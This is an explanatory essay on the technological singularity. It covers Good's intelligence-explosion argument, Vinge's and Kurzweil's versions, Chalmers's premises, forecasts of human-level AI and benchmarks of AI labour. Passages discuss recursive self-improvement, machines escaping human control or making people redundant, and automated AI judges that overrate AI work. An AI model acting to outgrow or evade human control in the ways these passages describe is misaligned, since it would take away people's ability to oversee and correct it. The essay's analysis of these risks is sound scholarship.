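# The singularity: whether AI could do everything people do and leave them nothing to contribute

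## What is meant by the singularity

The singularity, or technological singularity, is a hypothetical point at which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) goes beyond what people can understand and control. In the best-known version, engineers build a machine that can do everything a person can do. That machine designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and soon people have nothing left to contribute to producing goods or advancing knowledge.

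Writers use "the singularity" to mean several different things, and the story told about it combines three claims that could each turn out true or false independently. Many arguments about the singularity are hard to follow without knowing which meaning and which claim a writer has in mind.

### The history of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0, where it has no value. The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have applied the word to technology, though the evidence is a single secondhand sentence. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave no date for the conversation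 and was paraphrasing, so nobody can tell how much of the phrase is von Neumann's own. His account does not mention thinking machines. *Can We Survive Technology*, an essay von Neumann published in Fortune in 1955, described a "rapidly maturing crisis" and attributed it to technology outgrowing the space and organisation available for it on Earth. As far as the record shows, he was worried about technology in general.

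Irving John Good, a British statistician, brought machines into the idea. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the printed text of a lecture he gave at IBM, supposed that somebody had built a good enough thinking machine for, say, $100 million and then used it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He guessed that the first really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive somewhere between 1972 and 1988.

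The version that everyone quotes came a few years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the assertion that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself takes only a few lines:

- An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
- Designing machines is one of those activities.
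- So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. He left out this condition when he repeated the claim at the end of the paper. He also estimated the machine's value. Using someone else's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, he valued the machine at a million times as much. He warned that this value could be positive or negative, since the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. The philosopher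 David Chalmers later set out the argument premise by premise, and another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, discussed it at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in 1983, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition something like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its standard form. It listed four ways the singularity might come about: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote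 that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be thinking of ordinary progress getting faster and faster. Vinge thought the singularity required a superhuman mind, without which the world would only get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He compared the change to the evolutionary step from animals to humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran those simulations faster still would be to us roughly what we are to animals.

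The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a wide public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that computing and several other technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps build the next, and that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. By extrapolating these trends, he projected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and in 2024 he stood by both dates. He expects people to merge with the machines rather than be left behind by them.

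### Three senses in use

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2007 that these definitions of the singularity conflict with each other.

Kurzweil's singularity is **accelerating change**, in which progress speeds up along a curve regular enough to extrapolate until, at some date, the results become overwhelming. Vinge's is a **horizon**, a point past which prediction fails. He described it as the place where "our models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers, who extrapolate for a living, already felt an opaque wall across the future. Good's is an **intelligence explosion**, a sharp acceleration of AI progress that fits years of advances into months or less. It happens because AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still, a process called recursive self-improvement.

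These definitions conflict. If the curve is smooth enough for Kurzweil to name the year and describe life afterwards, there is no horizon in Vinge's sense. If an explosion happens, the curve bends upward and trend lines drawn beforehand are no longer much use. A horizon doesn't require an explosion, since a superhuman mind that took fifty years to arrive could be just as hard to predict as one that took a week.

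The confusion has practical effects. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as one continuous exponential with no single tipping point. That is at least arguable as a claim about accelerating change, but as a claim about Good's intelligence explosion it comes close to denying that there is one.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

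People who talk about the singularity call many kinds of growth "explosive". Two of these kinds should be distinguished, because only one has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate is constant, so every doubling takes the same time. It grows hyperbolically when its growth rate rises with its level, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table compares an exponential that doubles every five years with the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), where t is the year. Both start at 1 and reach 2 in year 5.

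| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 4 | no value |

The exponential grows at about 14% a year throughout. The hyperbola's growth rate is always a tenth of its level: 10% a year when the quantity stands at 1, 20% at 2, 100% at 10. Its first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and since 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10, infinitely many doublings fit into a single decade. For the first five years an observer would have trouble telling the two curves apart. (The exponential is actually slightly ahead.)

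No physical quantity reaches infinity. Energy or materials would run short first, or experiments would take too long, so a hyperbolic formula will stop applying some time before the date at which its value becomes infinite.

The distinction matters because most believers in a singularity neither need nor claim hyperbolic growth. Walsh (2016), a computer scientist, pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many of them argue only for exponential growth, which stays finite at every date. Kurzweil similarly conceded that his singularity is not infinite and only looks that way from a limited vantage point. Walsh also had another objection, which seems to me more damaging.

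Whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a chess program gains the same number of rating points every year while its computing power doubles, its progress is linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by computing power. There is no agreed unit of intelligence that would settle which kind of scale to use.

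### Three claims inside one scenario

The **capacity claim** is that AI can match everything a human can do, judged by results such as whether a proof is correct or a patient recovers. It does not address whether the machine understands or feels anything. An AI that can do the full range of tasks people can do is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Some authors count only work at a computer, while others include physical work. The definition also depends on which human the AI is compared with. Walsh asked whether the relevant level is that of an average person or of the smartest person who ever lived.

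The **explosion claim** is that AI at or near human level will set off an intelligence explosion. The result is usually called superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Arguments about the explosion claim often refer to compute, or computing capacity. Researchers measure it in operations per second. Kurzweil, for example, estimated the human brain's capacity at about 10^16 calculations per second. For a training run, the process in which an AI system learns from data, researchers count total operations.

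The **redundancy claim** is that people will then add nothing of value to production or knowledge. Two terms from economics make this claim more precise.

The marginal contribution of one person, or of all people, is what would be lost if their input disappeared and everything else readjusted. It can be much smaller than what they visibly produce. An agency might have ten translators who each produce 20 pages a day. If one leaves and her colleagues and their software take up the slack, the agency's output might fall only from 200 pages to 199, so her marginal contribution was one page. All ten translators together may contribute far more than ten pages, because without them there might be nobody to catch the software's errors and the agency might have nothing fit to sell. The redundancy claim is about people as a whole, so it is much stronger than the claim that any particular worker is dispensable.

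The labour share is the fraction of total income paid for human work. If an economy's income is 100 and wages come to 60, the labour share is 60%. Suppose income then rises to 1,000 while the labour share falls to 10%. Wages now come to 100, so workers as a group earn more even though their share is far smaller. A falling labour share alone is therefore weak evidence that human work has become redundant.

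In his 1959 lecture, Good combined all three claims in a sentence or two, and many later writers have done the same. But each claim can be true even if the other two are false.

AI's capacity might stop growing once it matches a competent person in every line of work. If each machine then cost about as much to run as a person costs to employ, people would still be worth hiring. B. V. Bowden had something like this in mind when he said on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because having children is an easier way to get another human brain. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably make it ultraintelligent for double the cost, though he gave no real argument for the figure. Walsh expected AI to pass human level within 30 or 40 years of 2016, but he doubted that runaway improvement would follow, because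 being skilled at a task is different from being able to improve one's skill at it. People might have to program much of the improvement themselves, with great difficulty.

An intelligence explosion could also happen without AI being able to do everything people do. AI research happens largely on computers, so an AI that was excellent at programming and designing experiments might speed up its own development enormously while robots stayed clumsy. People would still lay roofs and lift patients out of bed, at least until the new systems had designed better robots and somebody had built them in large numbers.

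Finally, people could become redundant slowly. Machines might take over one trade after another for a century and a half, with no year standing out, until nothing people did made any difference to output. AI would not have to match every human ability for this to happen. Tractors replaced farm horses by doing the work farmers were paying for, though they could not do everything a horse can. Vinge expected some of this displacement to come before the singularity. He listed, among the signs of its approach, automation moving into increasingly high-level jobs and leaving the truly productive work to a shrinking elite.

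## What it would take for AI to reproduce every human capacity

The capacity claim is that for every task some person can do, there could be an AI system that does it at least as well, judged by the result. The standard is the best person at each task, such as the best surgeon or the best violin maker, so a system that only matched an average adult at everything would fall short. The tasks could be divided among many specialised systems, as long as none were left out. Physical tasks count, so a system may need a body as well as a program.

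Engineers could reproduce every human capacity by copying the brain, or by building something that works differently but gets the same results, as a pocket calculator gets the same sums as a clerk. The best-known argument that human-level AI is possible relies on copying the brain, but almost all progress so far has come from the other approach. We can therefore infer little from the poor state of brain copying about how soon AI might match people.

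Because only results count, a program whose letter of condolence comforts a widow has done the job even if it feels nothing at all.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is the most literal way to reproduce human capacities. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described the basic idea as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

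A simulation reproduces what a system does outwardly, while an emulation also reproduces the internal steps that produce it, at some chosen level of detail. For example, software that lets a modern computer run games for a 1980s console is an emulator. It copies what the console's processor and memory do, but not the currents in the circuits, because nothing in the game depends on them.

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation must copy to reproduce a brain's behaviour. It may be enough to know which neurons connect, how strongly, and what makes each one fire. If behaviour also depends on the chemistry inside every connection, an emulation needs far more data and computing.

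One attraction of whole brain emulation is that a team could succeed without understanding how the brain's parts produce intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would be enough to have a database of low-level facts about those parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment.

A brain emulation can work even though chaos may make it diverge from the original. Even a circuit of three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that a tiny error at the start grows until the copy and the original behave differently. But brains already work despite noise, so the report required only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done. Reproducing a person's capacities requires no more than that. An emulated tax lawyer has to be good at tax law, but she doesn't need to have the same thoughts the original would have had at every moment.

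Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used this possibility to argue that human-level AI will come:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.

David Chalmers concluded that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries, unless something stops us from using our capacity to create it, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

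In the first premise, a machine is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys fit that description, and biology gives little reason to think the brain is different. Someone could still reject the premise by holding that a nonphysical mind influences the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he saw little evidence that it affects behaviour in ways an emulation couldn't capture. He didn't consider the matter entirely settled.

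The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Chalmers supported it by claiming that we can simulate physical processes as closely as we like. Even if that is true, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that a process can be computable in theory without being feasible to compute, and following every molecule in a brain might well be hopeless. The premise therefore depends on some coarser description being good enough, and there is little evidence on whether one is. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and almost forty years later there was still no software worm that did everything a real one does. In 2024 a consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, plans to thoroughly revise the 2008 roadmap to include what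 researchers have learned since.

The third premise is close to true by definition. An emulation behaves roughly as the person does, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

Even if we grant all three premises, they support a weaker conclusion than the capacity claim. Emulating one person reproduces only that person's abilities. Covering everything people can do would require scanning a great many people, and an emulated bricklayer would need a robot body about as capable as his human one. The argument is more useful against the view that human ability is entirely beyond the reach of engineering, since that view is false if the brain is a machine.

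### What evolution did

Chalmers also has an argument that doesn't depend on copying the brain: if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, as it did, then we can produce AI before long. His reasoning is that evolution tried variations blindly and kept what survived, whereas engineers can aim at a goal and skip many of the hopeless attempts.

The obvious worry is that intelligence may have needed a string of accidents so improbable that it arose on only one planet in a billion billion. We couldn't tell from our own history, because any species able to wonder about this lives on a planet where the accidents happened. Chalmers responded by adding to both premises of his argument that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who thinks it took extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise, which he found plausible. This clarifies where the disagreement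 lies, but it doesn't tell us how much luck was involved.

Time is another difficulty. Evolution produced human capacities over hundreds of millions of years, across a planet full of animals. Engineers have foresight, which evolution lacks, but that alone doesn't show how much of the work they can skip. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than half. He thought the hard part was finding the right algorithms, and he doubted that anyone would succeed by writing the whole program by hand. One route he left open was machine learning, the method behind today's systems, in which a program adjusts itself to data.

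### Gödel, skill and the Chinese room

Several philosophers have argued that machines will always lack something the human mind has, however good the engineering gets.

J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can equal a human mind, based on a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. The theorem covers any formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof, that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and consistent, meaning it never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". A consistent system cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas held that a person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, while a machine that works by the system's rules can never prove it. He held that the same argument applies to every other machine.

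The person has shown only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G itself is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. She might be confident of that if the system had only a short list of axioms. But if the system is supposed to describe all of her mathematical reasoning, mistakes included, it will be enormous, and she has no way to check whether it is consistent.

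The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended a more elaborate version in 1994 and concluded that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replied that an AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. If brains use such processes, engineers could build devices that use them too. Even a sound version of the argument would show only that people and machines differ somewhere in mathematics, which leaves open whether the difference ever matters to anybody's work.

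The AI programs of Hubert Dreyfus's day worked by applying explicit rules to symbols. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that human experts don't work this way. A good driver sees that the gap to the next car is too small without running through rules about following distance. He thought people acquire this know-how by having bodies and living among other people, and that nobody could ever write it all down as a list of facts.

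Dreyfus's argument has held up well as a criticism of rule-based programs. It doesn't rule out AI in general because, as Chalmers noted, it allows that the brain is a mechanical system that works by something other than rules and symbols, such as a network of neurons. Artificial neural networks also learn from examples without anyone writing out the rules. Dreyfus's claim about bodies is harder to dismiss. Language models have learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text alone, which counts against the strong form of the claim, but machines remain weakest at the skills people learn with their hands.

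John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the most famous of these objections. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes back answers that a native speaker would think another native speaker had written, but he understands none of it. Since a computer running a program does exactly the same thing, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Ned Block made a related point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation and simply looks up the right one.

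Philosophers still argue about the room. A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and become the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The economic question doesn't depend on who is right, because Searle grants at the outset that the room's answers are good. A firm that needs its contracts in Chinese could send them to the room and get usable contracts back, and its former translators would lose the business whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese. Chalmers set the objection aside for much the same reason, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. The exception is work where the customer is paying for a human being's understanding or company, because there the demand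 for a human provider matters more than the quality of the output.

### Which tasks count, and when forecasters expect them

If nothing in principle prevents AI from reproducing every human capacity, when might it do so? The answers depend heavily on the definition of human-level AI. Some definitions cover only cognitive work, others all tasks, and others all occupations.

For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 AI researchers answered questions almost identical to those in surveys from 2016 and 2022. One question was when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard. Respondents were to consider only what machines could do, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to leave out anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting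 on a jury.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that AI researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The forecast didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116.

These two answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Part of the explanation may be that different respondents answered the two questions, and that those asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering. It is easier to think of the difficulties when picturing a machine performing surgery than when considering "every task" in the abstract.

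The forecasts also moved much earlier after a year of rapid progress in AI. The date for every task went from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and the date for every occupation went from 2164 to 2116. The wording of the question still made a bigger difference, because the 2023 dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of AI scientists, economists, people from industry and policy research, and "superforecasters", who have an exceptional record of predicting events. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming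 they do, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

| Survey | What AI must do | Physical work counts? | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | No | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |

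The 2050 date is conditional, so a forecaster who gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and half of that by 2050, thinks there is only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The question was also about what panelists will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, describes an earlier case in which the institute confused the two. Its report presented a forecast of how many panelists would say that AI progress was "rapid" as if it were the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after a critic objected.

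The 2026 panel gave a later date than the AI researchers had given for AI to be able to do every task, including physical ones. It did so even though its question was easier in one important respect, since it didn't involve robots, and even though it had two and a half more years of progress to go on. The two results don't contradict each other, because different people answered and a 90th-percentile professional is a demanding standard. But none of these dates is reliable to within a decade or two.

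### Learning an unfamiliar game

Tests of current systems are better evidence of what AI can already do than forecasts are, although each test covers only a small part of what people can do. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well AI learns something new. The foundation puts an AI agent into a game it has never played and scores how efficiently it works out the rules. People can solve every game.

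When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about half a percent. By July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, in a run that cost $20,700. The next-best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%.

A score on a test like this can depend on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it what is happening in the game, manages its record of what it has tried and carries out its moves. A fair comparison of two companies' models would use the same harness for both. But the capacity claim is about what AI systems can do, so the harness counts as part of the system.

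Even a perfect score on the games would fall far short of showing that an AI has every human capacity. The games are small and self-contained, with fixed rules. They don't test whether an AI can deal with a customer who changes his mind halfway through a job, or lift and repair things.

### Doing a freelancer's job

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested something much closer to paid work. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and kept the 43 that suited a standardised test. They removed physical work (such as local photography), work that takes time to evaluate (such as improving a website's position in search results), and work that judges couldn't easily inspect in a web browser (such as back-end programming). They also excluded projects that require dealing with people.

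They then recruited 358 experienced freelancers and collected 550 projects, paying $41 on average for each sample of past work. After further checks and some additions from outside Upwork, they had 240 projects. Each has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

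Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They grade it as worse than, as good as, or better than the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in the top two grades. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy one and still fall below professional standards. According to Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators judge each project by majority vote and agree 94.4% of the time.

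The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 still led the leaderboard in July 2026. It is older than Claude Opus 5, so 15.8% probably understates what the best systems can do now.

Some of this sixfold rise came from more generous test conditions rather than better models. The first agents had $30 per project. Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. The second test is still a fair way to find out what AI can do.

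In one failed project, a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version looked much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were crude when viewed closely. In another, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was a malformed, untextured lump.

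An automated judge tends to miss this sort of thing. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it to agree with human evaluators on earlier models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed only 6.25%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at it, and operating such programs is one of current agents' weakest skills. Any claim that AI can do professional work is therefore suspect when the only judge was another AI.

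The length of a job is also a poor guide to whether AI can do it. On these projects, success rates didn't fall as the work took people longer, so the "time horizons" that researchers use to rate AI on programming tasks fit the results badly. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional does quickly.

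A low score on the index can make AI look further from human level than it is. Each comparison is with a specialist, and any one person who attempted all 240 projects, which include jewellery design, animation, architecture and sound engineering, would fail most of them. An AI that scores 15.8% could therefore be more versatile than any individual. It would still be far behind people collectively, and the capacity claim is about people collectively.

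A high score could mislead in the opposite direction. Brand and Burnham (2026) pointed out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even excellent results would not mean AI could take over a whole profession. By the time a project enters the index, somebody has already found out what the client wants, written it down and gathered the right files. For many architects, that preparation is a large part of the job, as is telling clients when what they want won't fit.

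### Physical work

Neither test involves a body, but much human work does. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over very little time. A more recent reason is that language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, and there is no comparable record of what hands feel when they tighten a bolt or turn a patient over in bed.

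Robots do well where engineers can control the surroundings or narrow the task. Industrial arms have welded cars for decades, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. Robots meant for general use were at an earlier stage in 2025. That November, the American company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had spent months at a BMW factory in South Carolina and had loaded, by its own count, more than 90,000 metal parts. This was production work, but the robots essentially repeated one movement, taking a part from a rack and placing it in a welding fixture.

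Homes are harder, because no two are alike. In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms that had not appeared in their training data. They put dishes in the sink and wiped up spills, slowly and with frequent mistakes. That October the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot called NEO. For chores the robot hadn't yet learned, the buyer could arrange for a 1X employee to put on a headset and operate it remotely.

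Robot demonstrations therefore need to be judged differently from tests on a computer. A film of a robot folding laundry doesn't show how many attempts failed, whether the robot had practised on that shirt, or whether a person was controlling it. Robotics also has no widely accepted equivalent of the Remote Labor Index. Such a test would have independent judges compare a robot's plumbing or nursing with a professional's across hundreds of ordinary jobs.

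## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

In 2010 Chalmers turned Good's few lines about an ultraintelligent machine into an argument that critics could accept or reject one step at a time. He used three labels. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

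1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each step after that. He also added "absent defeaters" to every premise, to cover wars, shortages and decisions not to go ahead.

This timetable is loose enough that someone who expects the last two steps to take a weekend and someone who expects them to take sixty years could both accept the argument. Much of the criticism applies only to the prediction that they will take a weekend.

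Chalmers rested the first premise mainly on brain emulation. The explosion itself depends on the other two.

### From AI to AI+

Chalmers thought AI+ would follow because people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents can't get more intelligent children by doing it better. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either, because making an already accurate copy of a brain more accurate won't make it smarter. But Chalmers expected that emulated researchers running on fast hardware would help find an extendible method. Machine learning looks more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

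Walsh asked why anyone should expect such improvements soon. Learning algorithms often reach a level of performance on a task that tweaking can't raise. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't improved their learning algorithms, which people had improved with difficulty. Walsh also pointed out that people find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

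This is a weak objection to the second premise, which doesn't require AI to improve itself, since people can make the improvements, as they have so far. It is a better objection to the third premise, which requires machines to do the designing. Even there, Walsh's observation about neural networks is out of date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists some minor cases in which AI has already helped to develop AI, including finding better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices.

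Walsh also doubted that human intelligence is a special tipping point, given how often science has shown that people are less special than they thought. But human level matters here because humans currently design AI. Once a machine is better at that job than they are, it can build things they couldn't. The threshold is therefore the skill of AI researchers at AI research, and a machine might reach it while still being very bad at other tasks, such as gardening. Walsh was right, though, that people may not be clever enough to build such a machine. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human abilities fall just short of what is needed, but he admitted the possibility.

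### The proportionality thesis

Suppose people build the first AI+. It is better than they are at designing AI, so it can build a machine more intelligent than any they could build. That machine can build an even better one, and so on until one of them counts as AI++.

This doesn't work if all we know is that each machine is more intelligent than its maker. In the table, human intelligence is 100 and the first machine scores 150 in both columns.

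| Generation | Each gain is half the previous gain | Each machine is 50% better than its maker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 175 | 225 |
| 3 | 187.5 | 337.5 |
| 10 | 199.9 | 5,767 |

In the middle column, every machine is more capable than its maker, but the total never reaches 200, however many generations there are. Walsh made the same point about gains that halve with each generation.

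The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought this made Chalmers's argument unsound. Chalmers replied that he had excluded shrinking gains by definition, because each machine in his sequence must beat its maker by at least a fixed amount. That answers McDermott's formal point, but we still need a reason to think such a sequence will exist.

The reason is supposed to be the **proportionality thesis**, which says that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

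The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, 49 successive gains of 10% are enough. But if each gain is half the previous one, starting at 10%, all the gains together come to about 21%.

Diminishing returns don't always impose a ceiling. Suppose successive generations gain 50, 50/2, 50/3, 50/4 and so on. The total will eventually pass any number, but it takes about 37 million generations to get from 100 to 1,000. We therefore need to know how quickly returns diminish as well as whether they do.

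Chalmers had little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person had made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objected that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries, so it doesn't show whether returns will hold up after many rounds of improvement. He added that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. And if Turing could design a computer and most people couldn't, it is odd to call the difference in their design abilities small. These criticisms seem right to me.

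A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley suggested a parody in which a superteacher is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Teaching people to teach is one kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form can't be enough to establish an explosion. Chalmers suspected that the limits of the pupils' brains would make returns diminish, whereas AI designers can change the "brain" itself. He accepted that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses to his paper had focused on it.

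### If intelligence isn't one quantity

The proportionality thesis assumes that intelligence comes in amounts, which many people reject. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the common assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked on a single scale, because a very capable AI may still fail at tasks that look easy. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends talk of an intelligence explosion by arguing that it only requires intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that all concepts do. A fuzzy concept is enough to support the claim that dogs are more intelligent than worms, but not the claim that one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, which is the kind of comparison the proportionality thesis relies on.

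Chalmers had a better answer: drop the word "intelligence". His argument works for any ability that helps its possessor create systems with more of the same ability, as programming might. An explosion in programming ability would also improve any other ability that rises with large enough gains in programming. He thought scientific ability was more likely to rise this way than the capacity to be happy. The abilities don't have to be in the same system, since an AI that was brilliant at programming and useless at chemistry might still write a program that was good at chemistry.

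This answer narrows the conclusion. An explosion in programming ability would extend to every other human ability only if those abilities improved along with programming, and we can't assume that they would.

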